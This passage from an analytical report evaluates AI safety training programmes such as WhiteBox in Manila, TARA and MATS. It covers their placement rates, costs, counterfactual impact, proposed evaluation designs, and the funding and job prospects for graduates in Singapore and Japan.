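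The last column multiplies the two forecasts and is less optimistic than either one alone. WhiteBox's staff thought they had about an even chance of placing three people from two cohorts by May 2025.

WhiteBox Research lowered its target twice. In its 2023 proposal, it aimed to produce at least three people who could do serious interpretability research by the end of the first nine months. By spring 2024 the goal was to have one fellow in a full-time research fellowship, and by that summer a half-time fellowship was enough. The change was sensible for such young beginners, but it also shows why an organiser should settle the definition of success before the course starts.

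WhiteBox raised its forecast probability of placing one fellow from 52% to 75% after Apart Research invited five fellows to join its research programme. The new figure is roughly right if each of the five independently had a one-in-four chance of taking up the offer at half-time or more. The public updates do not include the number who accepted.

Tan does not score the forecasts in the final grant reports, but links to the retrospective on the first cohort, which is a good starting point for scoring them. This will take some judgement, because all six forecasts assumed full funding for the second cohort and WhiteBox raised only part of it. A strict scorer would therefore cancel all six, while a more relaxed one would keep the three for 2024, because the shortfall could hardly have stopped existing fellows from solving a problem by September.

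WhiteBox did reach some of its earlier milestones. It slightly exceeded its recruitment targets of 50 applicants and 12 participants, and its fellows took third place in a research contest, which had been a target in the 2023 proposal. But there is no public count of how many of the 13 participants still work on AI safety. Kyle Reynoso, who later held a research fellowship, was not one of the 13 but taught the course.

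### How many MATS fellows stay in the field?

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites MATS for the claim that 80% of MATS alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded an organisation in the field. The 80% figure is the usual benchmark, but comparing it with TARA's 60% is close to useless for judging which programme teaches better, because the two figures measure very different things.

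"Working on AI safety" covers a wide range of situations. MATS followed up the scholars who stayed on for an extension after its spring 2024 programme. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on safety, and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. But only 6% were at technical safety organisations, while 33% were doing independent research, 22% were studying for doctorates and 17% had not found a job by December 2024. The percentages fit a group of 18, which would mean one person had joined a technical safety organisation and three had no job. Most of the scholars had wanted to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone doing so.

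MATS had selected these people twice, first for the programme and then for the extension. The market for safety researchers has grown since 2024, so the next cohorts probably did better. Still, a high placement rate can include many people living on grants or doctoral stipends, which is relevant to a beginner in Manila.

A later survey reports much better outcomes but is harder to believe. MATS (2026) analysed answers that 123 alumni gave in the third quarter of 2025, and could match 106 of them to recent cohorts. Its breakdown by cohort implies that about 95% of the 106 worked at an AI safety organisation and about 81% at a leading AI company. Most people have one main employer, so either the categories overlap heavily or somebody made a coding error. The written summary gives a different range for safety organisations, 50% to 80% or more. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound because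 successful alumni were more likely to answer.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also cites work by Chris Clay, who instead went through 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had listed one of nine late-stage fellowships, meaning ones that could lead straight to a job. MATS accounted for 218 of them and the governance programme GovAI for 118. None of the nine is an Asian programme. Clay used AI tools to extract the data and personal judgement to decide what counted as safety work, and estimated that about 80% were still in the field.

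This agrees with MATS's own figure, but Clay warned that the estimate was quick and used no formal definition. Some of the profiles belonged to people still on a fellowship, who were bound to count as working on safety. A bigger problem is that many alumni were missing, and those who have left for other work, such as banking, have less reason to list a safety fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay thought the profiles covered between a third and a half of all alumni. Assuming none of the missing alumni worked on safety, the true rate would be 40% with half covered and 27% with a third covered. That assumption is extreme, and some senior people may also have removed old fellowships from their profiles, but the gap between 27% and 80% shows how much the result depends on the alumni the search missed.

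Clay's data are more reliable on movement between programmes, since the profiles list it directly. Of the 647 people, 72 (11%) did another fellowship afterwards. The share was 7% for MATS and 20% for ERA, a British fellowship. A second fellowship can be a good use of someone's time. But if every fellowship counts as a placement, two organisers can each report a success for one person who has gone through three programmes and has not yet been offered a job.

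Clay also roughly estimated that 4.5% of the group, around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Organisers such as WhiteBox worry about this outcome, but an overall placement rate does not show what people who left the field are doing.

### Should a beginners' course place as many?

Late-stage fellowships ought to place more of their participants than introductory courses. MATS accepted about 5% of applicants for its summer 2026 round, while TARA's pilot accepted 46%, so MATS starts with people who are much closer to being employable. Its fellows also do research full-time for three months, which deters people who are only curious, and they leave with a project and a mentor who can recommend them. A TARA graduate has spent three weeks on a project and may have kept a job in another field, such as banking, throughout the course. MATS's older alumni have also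 had several years to find a position, while TARA's have had one.

An invented example shows how a good course can have a low rate. Suppose 100 people in Manila finish a bootcamp, 30 get into a late-stage fellowship, and 80% of those end up in safety work. The bootcamp's eventual rate would be 24% and the fellowship's 80%, even though the same 24 people went through both. Several of the other 70 might have learned that they dislike the work, which is useful to know before leaving a job.

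For a course like TARA, the share of participants who reach a competitive fellowship is therefore a fair measure of success, if the organisers name the fellowships. The names matter because TARA's two examples, SPAR and LASR, require very different commitments. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that programmes probably keep fewer people in the field if they are short or remote, or if they admit many people who are not yet committed to it. Most of the Asian courses are short, part-time or open to people who are still deciding, so 80% would be an unreasonable target for them.

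### What does a place cost?

The published budgets range from $67 to nearly $8,000 a person, and much of that spread comes from what each organiser chose to include.

| Programme | Money | People | Cost per person | Organisers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP, Singapore, 2025 (planned) | US$15,304 | 12 places | US$1,275 | Excluded |
| WhiteBox, Manila, first cohort | US$72,490 | 13 accepted | US$5,576 | Included |
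| WhiteBox, Manila, second cohort | US$93,200 | Target of 12 finishing the training | US$7,767 | Included |
| TARA, Australia, 2025 | A$18,880 | 21 started | A$899 (very roughly US$580) | Excluded |
| AI Safety India, 2025 (planned) | US$6,710 or US$34,210 | Target of 100 | US$67 or US$342 | Excluded or included |

On these numbers, RECAP appears to cost less than a quarter as much as WhiteBox's first cohort. But RECAP's figure, from its proposal on Manifund, covers only the venue, operations support, computing credits and T-shirts, not the organisers' pay. WhiteBox's money paid several part-time staff for months before the first class, while they recruited participants, wrote the course and improved their own research skills.

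AI Safety India has two budgets for the same course, and the one that includes staff pay is five times the one that doesn't. For WhiteBox, Tan itemises $12,420 of the first cohort's $72,490, and 71% of that went on salaries. If salaries took the same share of the total, everything else came to about $1,600 per participant, not far above RECAP's $1,275. The estimate is loose because the itemised spending covers only the first few months, but pay very likely explains most of the gap between the two programmes' total costs per participant.

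The two programmes offered different amounts of training. A WhiteBox fellow who completed both phases would have spent about 240 to 360 hours on training and research over 24 weeks, while RECAP's four weeks would have come to about 160 hours at 40 hours a week. RECAP's participants would have had to give up a month of work or study without a stipend, and no budget accounts for this. RECAP's $15,304 was only a request, whereas WhiteBox raised its money and used it to teach people. WhiteBox's $72,490 may be too low, since Tan mentions two grants from the Long-Term Future Fund towards the first cohort and the fundraising total may include only one of them.

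TARA's accounts are the most useful for planning because they separate fixed from variable costs. One more participant would have added about A$382, which leaves roughly A$10,900 that the organisers had to spend whatever the size of the group. For *n* participants under one teaching assistant, the cost per person in Australian dollars is then about

10,900 ÷ n + 382.

This gives A$900 per participant with 21 participants, and about A$800 with 26, the number TARA assigned to each assistant in 2026. TARA's pilot was unusually cheap because its venues were free and its organisers were volunteers or were paid from other grants. One organiser estimated that the format would normally be 5 to 15 times cheaper than an in-person fellowship, and that the pilot might have been more than 20 times cheaper. For the second round of 2026, TARA advertised for teachers at A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a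 week. Over 14 weeks that is A$14,560 per teacher. If each teacher has 26 participants, it is A$560 per participant, more than 60% of the pilot's total cost per participant.

The pilot's A$18,880 works out at about A$2,100 for each of the nine graduates with a known job or fellowship. This figure leaves out the organisers' time and attributes all nine placements to TARA, including any graduates who would have found a place without it. It also excludes spending on further training before a graduate gets a job. A graduate who goes on to MATS, for example, will receive a US$19,200 stipend over 12 weeks, plus housing and travel.

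## Would the graduates have entered the field anyway?

Broeren, TARA's programme manager, reports that nine of 15 traced graduates had a safety job or a fellowship within a year. Nobody knows how many of the nine would have got there without the course. The course's counterfactual impact is the number who would not have, and a high placement rate does not show that this number is large. If a bootcamp accepts ten people, eight of whom already have the skill and determination to find a safety job, its placement rate will be about 80% even if it teaches them nothing.

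BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that of 342 people who took the course, 123 (36%) later worked roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 at the start. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work in the field and had tentative plans to do so. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. The share of students the course moved into safety work could therefore be anywhere from about 6% (counting only the 20) to 31% (counting all 105). The low figure is probably too low, because some of the 85 might have given up on their plans without the course.

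*Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program* follows both accepted and rejected applicants to an American scheme for young medical researchers. Among those still in research, 47 of 65 participants (72%) later won funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, compared with 105 of 180 rejected applicants (58%). The rejected applicants also published almost as many papers a year as the participants. The scheme probably raised the share who won NIH funding by at most 14 percentage points, and by less if the selectors chose people who were already more likely to succeed.

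### What the programmes publish

In 2026 an evaluation specialist new to AI safety audited the published results of 17 training programmes, including MATS, ARENA, SPAR, BlueDot Impact and Anthropic's fellowship. The specialist searched with AI tools, then checked every figure against the programmes' own pages.

| What the auditor looked for | Programmes that had published it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
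| A comparison group, or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate for the survey behind the results | 2 |
| Caveats next to the main figure | 2 |

Programmes that mention counterfactual impact generally ask participants what they think would have happened otherwise. According to *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 78% of the alumni who answered thought they might not have published their work if they had not joined MATS. That figure is hard to interpret because it combines "possibly" and "probably", and someone who thinks they would very likely have published anyway could still tick "possibly". The auditor was more struck by another answer, that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen may well have entered the field without MATS, though they would not have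 got a mentor just by being willing to work unpaid.

AI Safety Camp, an online research programme with a small budget, was the only one of the 17 to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Holton and Yagudin (2024), who wrote it for the consultancy Arb Research, warn that the camp draws people who are already interested in AI safety. Participants who seem to have made a big shift into research might have made it without the camp.

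None of the 17 is based in Asia, and no course in Asia appears to have published a comparison group. A few of the Asian courses do better on the auditor's other tests. TARA reports how many people its survey results and placement figure are based on, and WhiteBox set numerical targets before its first class, although it later lowered them. ML4Good, which ran the Singapore bootcamp, responded to the audit by publishing an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate, the full cost per outcome and caveats. ML4Good also said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort. But it runs about 12 bootcamps a year, so combined results would be weak evidence about the 14 people who met in Singapore.

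### Would the employer have hired someone just as good?

A graduate who got a job only because of a course may still add little to the field if the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. Suppose 20 graduates of a London bootcamp find safety jobs. If 12 of them would have found one anyway, the bootcamp brought in eight new people. If employers could have filled six of those eight posts with equally good candidates, the field has gained the work of two people. The gain is larger if the six candidates who missed out find other safety jobs than if they leave the field.

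Displacement like this is most likely where many similar people apply for each post. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research programmes in 2026, while the field is short of experienced researchers and managers. An employer hiring a junior researcher in London therefore probably has a good second choice. The auditor found that only 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, had come close to measuring this, with 15 reported cases in which an employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering.

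How a programme helps its graduates also matters. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 credited it with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. A new skill lets someone do work they could not do before, whereas a stronger CV mainly moves them ahead of other applicants. One reader of the audit replied that employers benefit from the CV too, because a place on a selective programme saves them the work of assessing strangers. That benefit is real but much smaller than the benefit of an extra researcher.

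Founders are the clearest exception to displacement, because they create jobs. In the MATS analysis, Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". This is one person's opinion, but a founder is better placed than most alumni to judge what would have happened.

### Is Manila different?

WhiteBox's fellows in Manila may have been much less likely than Londoners to enter the field on their own, because in 2024 there was little else in Manila to join in person. Someone turned down by a course in London can go to another reading group that week. This is the best argument that a programme in Asia could have a large counterfactual impact even with a modest placement rate. Suppose 20 of every 100 graduates in Manila find safety work and hardly any would have done so without the course, while in London 80 of every 100 find it but 70 would have done so anyway.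 The Manila course would then have brought in about 20 extra people per 100 graduates, and the London course ten.

Applicants in Manila could also study online with BlueDot or work through ARENA's exercises for free. They had heard of AI safety before they applied or soon after. Tan mentions that one of WhiteBox's 13 participants had already done contract work for an organisation with AI safety funding.

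The answer to the second question could differ from the answer to the first, even in the same city. If a WhiteBox graduate wins a remote job at a London organisation, the runner-up, who could live anywhere, may be just as good. If the job is advising a Philippine ministry or checking a chatbot's answers in Filipino, there may be no runner-up. A course in Manila could therefore bring in people who would not otherwise have entered the field, yet add little to it if they all compete for the same junior posts at London organisations.

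TARA is well placed to test the first half of this because it teaches the same course in Sydney, which has other routes into the field, and in Manila, which has few. Its organisers could check what accepted and rejected applicants in each city are doing 18 months later. If the course matters more where there are fewer alternatives, the gap between the two groups should be wider in Manila. Testing the second half requires asking employers. The auditor suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if this person had not applied.

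### Comparing people on either side of the line

The auditor's proposal for the first question is a regression discontinuity, a standard method in economics and education research. Many programmes give each applicant a score and accept people above a certain line. Those who score 71 when the line is 70 are probably very similar to those who score 69, but only the first group gets the training. If the share who later work in the field rises gradually with the score and then jumps at 70, the jump is an estimate of what the programme did. In its simplest form the evaluator fits

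outcome = a + b × (score − line) + effect × accepted,

where "accepted" is 1 for people who got in and 0 for those who did not. The term with *b* allows for the fact that higher scorers tend to do better anyway, and "effect" is the size of the jump.

The auditor proposes using full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision as the main outcome, with publications as a second measure. Anyone can look up both on LinkedIn or in conference proceedings, so the evaluator doesn't have to rely on survey responses. Readers of the audit sensibly suggested that the evaluator publish the definitions and planned analysis before seeing any data, and that whoever decides what counts as safety work not know which applicants got in.

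The method works only if selectors are poor at telling apart applicants near the cutoff, and they seem to be. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* concludes that fine ranking within the top fifth of applicants is "largely guesswork". A senior researcher who looked back at early ratings of 60 junior researchers found that the two who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

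Small training schemes elsewhere have compared participants with rejected applicants, though without the regression. An American cancer-prevention fellowship that takes 10 to 15 people a year has done so at least twice. *Outcomes of the NCI cancer prevention fellowship program* compares 355 former fellows with 569 people who reached the interview but did not take part. The fellowship needed its intakes from 1987 to 2024 to reach those numbers. *Building capacity* uses only five years of admissions to compare 197 people who attended a short research-training institute with 125 unsuccessful applicants.

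The closest example from an organisation active in Asia is Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective*. It covers a six-month careers programme that Impact Academy ran in Europe in 2022 and 2023, before it recruited for AI safety fellowships. Staff wrote to 30 of the best rejected applicants and offered each a $20 gift card for answering a survey. Fourteen replied, and ten of them had done nothing similar in the meantime. Staff then rated everyone's likely contribution on a scale where 10 meant taking up, or being close to, a junior role in a priority field. They reported that the rejected applicants scored 40% lower than the fellows.

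The figure is too high because the fellows' total covers 25 people, apparently including four who dropped out, while the staff scaled the rejected applicants' total to 21. The gap per person is about a third. It would have disappeared if two more of the 14 rejected applicants had scored highly, and the raters knew who had been on their own programme. Still, Impact Academy made the comparison with only a survey and a few gift cards, and none of the 17 audited programmes has published as much.

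### Could WhiteBox do it?

WhiteBox's first cohort had 53 applicants and 13 places. The simplest comparison would be between the 13 who got in and the 13 who came closest. The first difficulty is that there is no single ranking from 1 to 53, because WhiteBox selected in three rounds and anyone who failed on the puzzles or essays never received a coding score or an interview. The natural comparison group is the people WhiteBox interviewed and turned down, but their number is not public.

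The two groups also differed in ways that a score would not capture. WhiteBox chose beginners with high potential, and Tan notes that some rejected applicants knew more about machine learning. Those applicants might have done better than the fellows with or without the course. WhiteBox also invited everyone it rejected to its online community, where they could talk to the fellows, and they could presumably apply again for the second cohort. Both opportunities would make the groups more alike and hide part of the course's effect.

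Rejected applicants elsewhere get help too. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* analysed rejection letters from 20 organisations and found that almost all advised people to reapply, while nearly half recommended BlueDot. An evaluator would therefore be comparing a programme with whatever its rejected applicants did next, which often includes other training. That comparison is useful to a donor deciding whether to fund one more course.

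Even with perfect records, 13 people in each group would be far too few to show whether the course made a difference. Suppose eight of the fellows (62%) had a safety job or fellowship 18 months later, against five of the near misses (38%). If the course had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about 43% of the time. Most researchers would need to see something like ten against four before they took the result seriously.

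### How many people would it take?

Suppose the true placement rate is 60% for people who take a course and 40% for similar people who don't. Evaluators usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there. The number needed in each group is then about

n = [ 1.96 √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) ]² ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97,

where 0.5 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Smaller effects need many more people. Telling 60% from 50% takes about 390 in each group. For a beginners' course that raises the rate from 5% to 10%, it takes about 435. These numbers are for a plain comparison of two groups, and a regression discontinuity would need more still.

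No single course in Asia is large enough to answer this question, so the organisers would have to pool their data, using the same definition of a placement and the same follow-up date. WhiteBox's two cohorts, ML4Good's camp and the Manila, Tokyo and Singapore groups in TARA's first 2026 round come to about 76 participants, assuming TARA's participants were split evenly among its cities. The pooled result would be an average over very different courses, so it could not show whether WhiteBox's five months worked better than ML4Good's nine days.

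TARA could nearly reach 97 by combining its 2025 cohort with all six cities from early 2026. But it may not have enough narrowly rejected applicants, because it was still trying to fill nine places shortly before the 2026 course began and had probably admitted anyone close to the line. The same problem arises wherever organisers accept everyone who meets a fixed standard and leave the remaining places empty.

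Larger programmes could detect a difference more easily. ML4Good typically interviews about 40 people for each bootcamp and accepts around 20, so five bootcamps would supply about 100 participants and 100 interviewed applicants who were not accepted. In summer 2026 MATS made about 120 offers and put roughly 63 more people on a waiting list. Comparing those two groups would give MATS an almost three in four chance of distinguishing a 60% rate from a 40% rate, and a second round of the same size would raise that chance to about 95%. MATS would have to account for people later admitted from the waiting list, and to compare people within each mentor's list, because mentors rank their own applicants.

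One of ML4Good's staff objected that comparing the 15th and 16th applicants would miss whatever the camp does for its best three or so participants. The organisers run each camp mainly for those few, who they expect to achieve more than the other 12 combined. The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a course may make more difference to applicants near the cutoff. Both could be right, since a little help for an exceptional researcher might be worth more than a career change by an average one. Organisers could at least use the comparison to decide whether to add five more places.

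### Is there time for a trial?

Some readers wanted stronger evidence and suggested that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that the programme exists to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, and that it need not be the only reason they get there. Kidd expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so every cohort matters. Mentors are also volunteers who choose their own fellows, and the best mentors would not accept a fellow picked by lottery. The most important results, such as new organisations, take another 6 to 18 months to appear, and by then MATS has run more rounds.

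These are fair objections to a lottery, though MATS's own analysis gives less reason to fear that it would select worse fellows. If ranking near the top is mostly guesswork, drawing lots between the last few people accepted and the first few on the waiting list should make the cohort very little weaker. The objections hardly apply to the auditor's proposal, which uses decisions that mentors have already made, so it would not require mentors to take anyone or weaken any cohort.

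An evaluator could also compare how many months MATS fellows and near misses took to find a first safety job. *MATS alumni impact analysis* has only participants' own estimates of how much sooner they published, with 10% reporting that MATS brought their publications forward by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. *Early-career setback and future career impact*, which compares scientists who narrowly won NIH grants with those who narrowly missed, shows why the length of the follow-up matters. The near misses each received $290,000 less NIH funding over the first five years, but the difference disappeared over the next five, and they went on to outperform the winners. If a fellowship works the same way, its benefit is mostly a head start, which matters much more to someone who expects transformative AI in three years than to someone who expects it in 20.

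Kidd also pointed out that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, has investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. He thought its staff might judge the work better than outside evaluators who lack technical knowledge, although he would welcome a capable independent evaluator. Critics replied that a funder choosing between grants is asking a different question from an evaluator measuring what a programme caused, and that nobody can check or learn from a private report.

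Private assessments are even less useful to small programmes in Asia. One of WhiteBox's fundraising rounds on Manifund brought in 14 donations, each between $10 and $575. Those donors cannot read Coefficient Giving's assessments, and there is no evidence that it has assessed WhiteBox.

### Asking the people who were turned away

Rejected applicants gave their details to apply for a course, and studying their careers is a different use of that data. The auditor advises programmes to ask past applicants for fresh consent or to document why the study is justified without it, which European data-protection law calls the legitimate interests test. The evaluator should replace names with codes and report only on groups. Organisers in Manila, Singapore or Bangalore would have to check their own countries' rules.

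The sensitive information is the link between a person and a rejection. LinkedIn profiles are public, but a future employer might be very interested in a private file that connects one to a low interview score. Replacing names with codes gives little protection in a small group. Anyone who knows Manila's programmers could recognise an informatics medallist in a table of 13 people, so WhiteBox's results would be safer inside a pooled study.

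Many rejected applicants will not reply if they are asked for consent afterwards. At Impact Academy's response rate, an evaluator would have to contact about 208 of them to hear from 97, and those who had found a safety job might be more likely to reply. Consent is easier to get from future cohorts, because organisers can add a box to the application form that applicants tick to let them look up their careers later, whatever the decision. Many applicants already tick a similar box that lets organisations share their details with one another, and one reader of the rejection post was invited to apply for jobs that way. Kairos, the non-profit that backs AI Safety Diliman's accelerator, is building a shared, consent-based database of applicants and participants. If Asian programmes joined it and added the consent box to their forms, they could start collecting a comparison group with their next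 intake.

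## Is there paid safety work in Asia for those who finish?

Asia has some paid safety work, but few of the jobs suit someone who has just finished a Saturday course. In China, most safety researchers are probably at universities. Elsewhere, the clearest openings are in Singapore, where employers mostly want experience. Japan has very few paid jobs for the many people willing to do the work. Roughly 100 people there belong to independent safety groups or do research on their own, and together they hold the equivalent of 2.5 full-time jobs.

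### Who is hiring?

SASH reports in *Head of Operations*, a job advertisement from autumn 2026, that it has grown from the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff in December 2025 to 10, and expects to reach 20 within a few months. It also plans to open a permanent Singapore office for up to 40 people. The operations job pays about US$125,000 to $175,000, more than SASH offered its executive director a year earlier. SASH can now sponsor work visas for Singapore or Britain, so a Filipino engineer could apply.

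Some of the new jobs will be in London, where SASH's founder mainly lives and where it may open an office. More than 70% of the team had another career before AI safety, which is more encouraging for a 35-year-old software engineer than for a 21-year-old student. Competition is also likely to be strong, since SASH says its programmes attract up to 6,000 applicants per cohort.

FAR.AI announced its new office in *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026) but did not say how many people would work there. One of its projects, with IMDA, studies how persuasive chatbots are and what that could mean for vulnerable users. FAR.AI has more than 50 staff worldwide, according to its vacancy notice *Research Engineer*, and planned to expand its research team from 15 to more than 30 during 2026. Even if a third of the new researchers went to Singapore, that would be about five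 jobs. In another notice, *Research Scientist*, FAR.AI asks for a doctorate or several years of research experience. It employs people outside the United States and Singapore through other firms, so someone with those qualifications could work for it from Manila.

Universities and government agencies also recruit. NTU advertised for an AI Engineer (Safety), a post that involved looking at AI from a multilingual and multicultural perspective. The five testing firms that Singapore has accredited may also offer jobs, but they do not appear to publish how many AI testers they employ.

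The big AI companies' Asian offices are a less promising source of safety jobs than they look. Anthropic already had offices in Tokyo, Bengaluru, Seoul and Sydney when it announced one for Singapore. It was hiring for nine roles there, including sales, marketing and applied AI, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic to set up fifth APAC office in Singapore* (2026). It opened the office in October and signed an agreement with the government that includes technical exchanges on evaluating its models, according to Koh's *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (2026). These could create work for testers, but neither side has announced any jobs.

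OpenAI plans to have about 200 staff in Singapore within a few years. The Next Web's *OpenAI plants its first overseas applied-AI lab in Singapore* describes its lab there as a unit for deployment and partnerships, not frontier research. A TARA graduate might well get a job there helping customers deploy AI, but that would not be safety work.

### From a study group to a community of volunteers

AI Safety Tokyo began in January 2023 as a weekly study group, which its founder paid for personally because visa problems ruled out fundraising. It held 47 meetings in its first year, typically with seven people. Of the 52 people who came, 31 returned at least once. The group counted at least four who had changed career direction, although one was still considering a move into safety research and another was still looking for a job. The founder later asked donors to pay for that year's work retrospectively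 but received no bids.

Over the next two years or so the total rose to about 100 people, and the group helped run two international conferences. The group continued after its founder moved back to Britain in late 2024, though by 2025 its seminars were monthly. Its members are mostly mid-career professionals and academics, who care more about job security than students do. AI Safety Tokyo reported that many of its regulars wanted to work on safety but could not find suitable openings in Japan, and it appealed to universities and companies in Tokyo to supervise or hire them.

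By August 2026 there were several more groups but hardly any more salaries. Koskinen of AI Safety Tokyo spent about 120 hours collecting financial information and grant applications from people in the field:

| Group in Japan | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Shiba AI Lab | About 35 researchers | Almost none |
| Independent researchers | About 25 | Almost none |
| AI Safety Tokyo | 6 board members | Almost none |
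| AI Alignment Network | 6 board members | Almost none |
| AGI Hub | 4 board members | $1,250 a month for one employee |
| TARA Tokyo | 3 part-time teaching assistants | About half a full-time job |
| Other groups | About 25 part-time volunteers | Almost none |

Some people probably appear in more than one row. Not everyone in the table is a beginner, since researchers at Shiba AI Lab have presented at ICML and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences.

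Koskinen estimates that these groups could usefully employ about 35 researchers and 10 other staff in 2027 if donors gave another $2.1 million. Koskinen runs one of the groups that would benefit, and says so at the start of the post. The spreadsheet behind the estimates is public, so donors can check each group's figures.

### Would $2.1 million pay for 44 people?

The plan would raise paid staff from 2.5 to 44 full-time equivalents. Its $2.1 million budget comes to about $50,600 for each of the 41.5 new jobs, but Koskinen puts the cost of employing a mid-career researcher at $60,000, a $40,000 salary plus 50% for taxes, insurance and administration. At that rate, the new jobs would cost about $2.5 million. Cheaper support staff or people starting partway through the year could explain the difference, but the budget still looks tight because researchers also need computing time and somewhere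 to work.

The comparison with the United States works like this:

ratio = (US salary × 1.3) ÷ (Japanese salary × 1.5),

where 1.3 and 1.5 add each country's employment costs. With American salaries of $80,000 to $110,000, employing someone there costs 1.7 to 2.4 times as much. Koskinen gives 1.8 to 2.3 after rounding.

The saving depends heavily on the exchange rate and the assumed salary. The $40,000 salary is 6.5 million yen at about 162 yen to the dollar, so a stronger yen would reduce the saving. It is also an average for mid-career researchers in Japan, and someone who can publish at ICML could probably earn much more at a technology company in Tokyo. The table shows the effect of changing each assumption in turn.

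| Assumption | Cost of one researcher in Japan | US cost ÷ Japanese cost | Researchers for $2.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koskinen's figures | $60,000 | 1.7–2.4 | 35 |
| Yen rises to 120 to the dollar | $81,000 | 1.3–1.8 | 26 |
| Salaries are 50% higher | $90,000 | 1.2–1.6 | 23 |
| Both | $122,000 | 0.9–1.2 | 17 |

The calculation understates the saving from hiring in Japan, because it compares mid-career pay there with entry-level pay in America. In an older notice, also titled *Research Engineer*, FAR.AI listed a salary range of $80,000 to $175,000, the top of which is far above the $110,000 that Koskinen used. Hiring in Japan is therefore probably cheaper at today's exchange rate. But the lower pay also gives someone earning $40,000 in Tokyo a strong reason to apply to SASH or FAR.AI.

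The plan's speed is a bigger worry than its price. SASH's staff grew about eightfold in less than a year, from a very small base, and Japan's groups would need to grow nearly eighteenfold. This would be easier because many of the recruits already do the work as volunteers and would be going full-time, but somebody would still have to supervise 35 researchers. Koskinen estimates that $426,000, enough for about seven people at $60,000 each, would remove the worst bottlenecks, but thinks the groups would probably need a different plan if they got only that much. A donor who doubts the larger plan could still learn a good deal from how those seven people did.

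### Why do people in Japan fail to get grants?

Koskinen knows about a dozen people who came to Japan from abroad, did independent safety research for about six months, could not get funding and left the field. Koskinen has spoken to roughly a third of the community, so expects the real number to be two to four times as high. That is a guess and may be an overestimate, because a well-connected organiser may already know most of the people who left. Some of those who left had been through MATS, ARENA or another good programme, so a graduate whom one organiser counts as a successful placement can be out of the field a year later.

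These people had moved to Japan and may have had fewer savings or contacts there than locals. Their experience is therefore weaker evidence about local graduates, many of whom have an ordinary job to fall back on and can keep doing safety work in the evenings.

People close to Koskinen submitted 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026, and the only successful ones were for very small grants to cover event venues. Winning a Western grant can take 50 to 200 hours of work, and most research grants last only six to 12 months. Visa, tax or banking rules prevent some people from accepting foreign money. Koskinen admits that some applicants' plans are not clear enough, so part of the funding gap may be due to how donors judged the proposals.

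Koskinen wants to set up a Japanese non-profit fund that would apply to foreign donors and pass the money on. If 20 people each applied to five donors, they would write 100 applications. With the fund, they would write one each and the fund would write five, for a total of 25. That would save much time and solve some of the legal problems. However, it would not bring in new money, and one donor's refusal could affect all 20 people. The fund would also need someone from outside the main groups to help choose recipients, since its founders would otherwise be judging their own colleagues.

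Japan has apparently already tried to set up a funding organisation. AI Safety Tokyo's founder described ALIGN, the AI Alignment Network, as a new Japanese funder around the end of the group's first year. Koskinen lists it with six board members and almost no budget.

### Why doesn't the government's money reach them?

The Japanese institute's 8.8 billion yen would cover Koskinen's $2.1 million more than 25 times over. But the institute has no grant programme, and most of Japan's other public money for safety research goes through two schemes designed for companies and consortia. One pays for projects commissioned by NEDO, a state agency for industrial research, and the other, GENIAC, subsidises computing. A group of volunteers with no accountant would struggle to win or manage such a contract.

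Reporting rules add to the problem. If a $30,000 payment needs nearly as much paperwork as a $3 million one, officials have reason to prefer the larger. The institute also answers to the industry ministry, which wants to attract investment in AI, and many of its leaders are still executives at large technology companies. Koskinen believes these arrangements leave the institute's leaders little time for small groups worried about extinction, and little interest in them. That part of the account is based on conversations with staff and people who know them, and the institute might describe its priorities differently.

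Public money pays for safety research elsewhere in Japan. Japan AISI's *List of AI safety initiatives* (2025) includes projects at the National Institute of Informatics on safety data sets, large experiments with human raters, and automated red-teaming over several turns of conversation. RIKEN, a national research institute, studies adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Koskinen's figure of 2.5 jobs leaves these researchers out, so it greatly understates paid safety work in Japan. A graduate who speaks Japanese and has a doctorate may have a better chance of a job at one of these institutes than at a non-profit.

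### Does a country need a speciality first?

A Tokyo engineer, replying to Koskinen, argues that Japan needs a clearer strategy before it needs more money. The engineer accepts that money is short but says more of it will not keep people in a country without a research speciality, and points to Singapore, which chose verification, and the Philippines, which chose technical AI governance, as examples to follow.

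Singapore's experience partly supports this argument. SASH grew after it changed from a local community group into an international research organisation, and it had a prototype for checking AI computation to show donors and officials. But it got funding for nine more staff during the same months, so it is unclear from its growth which mattered more.

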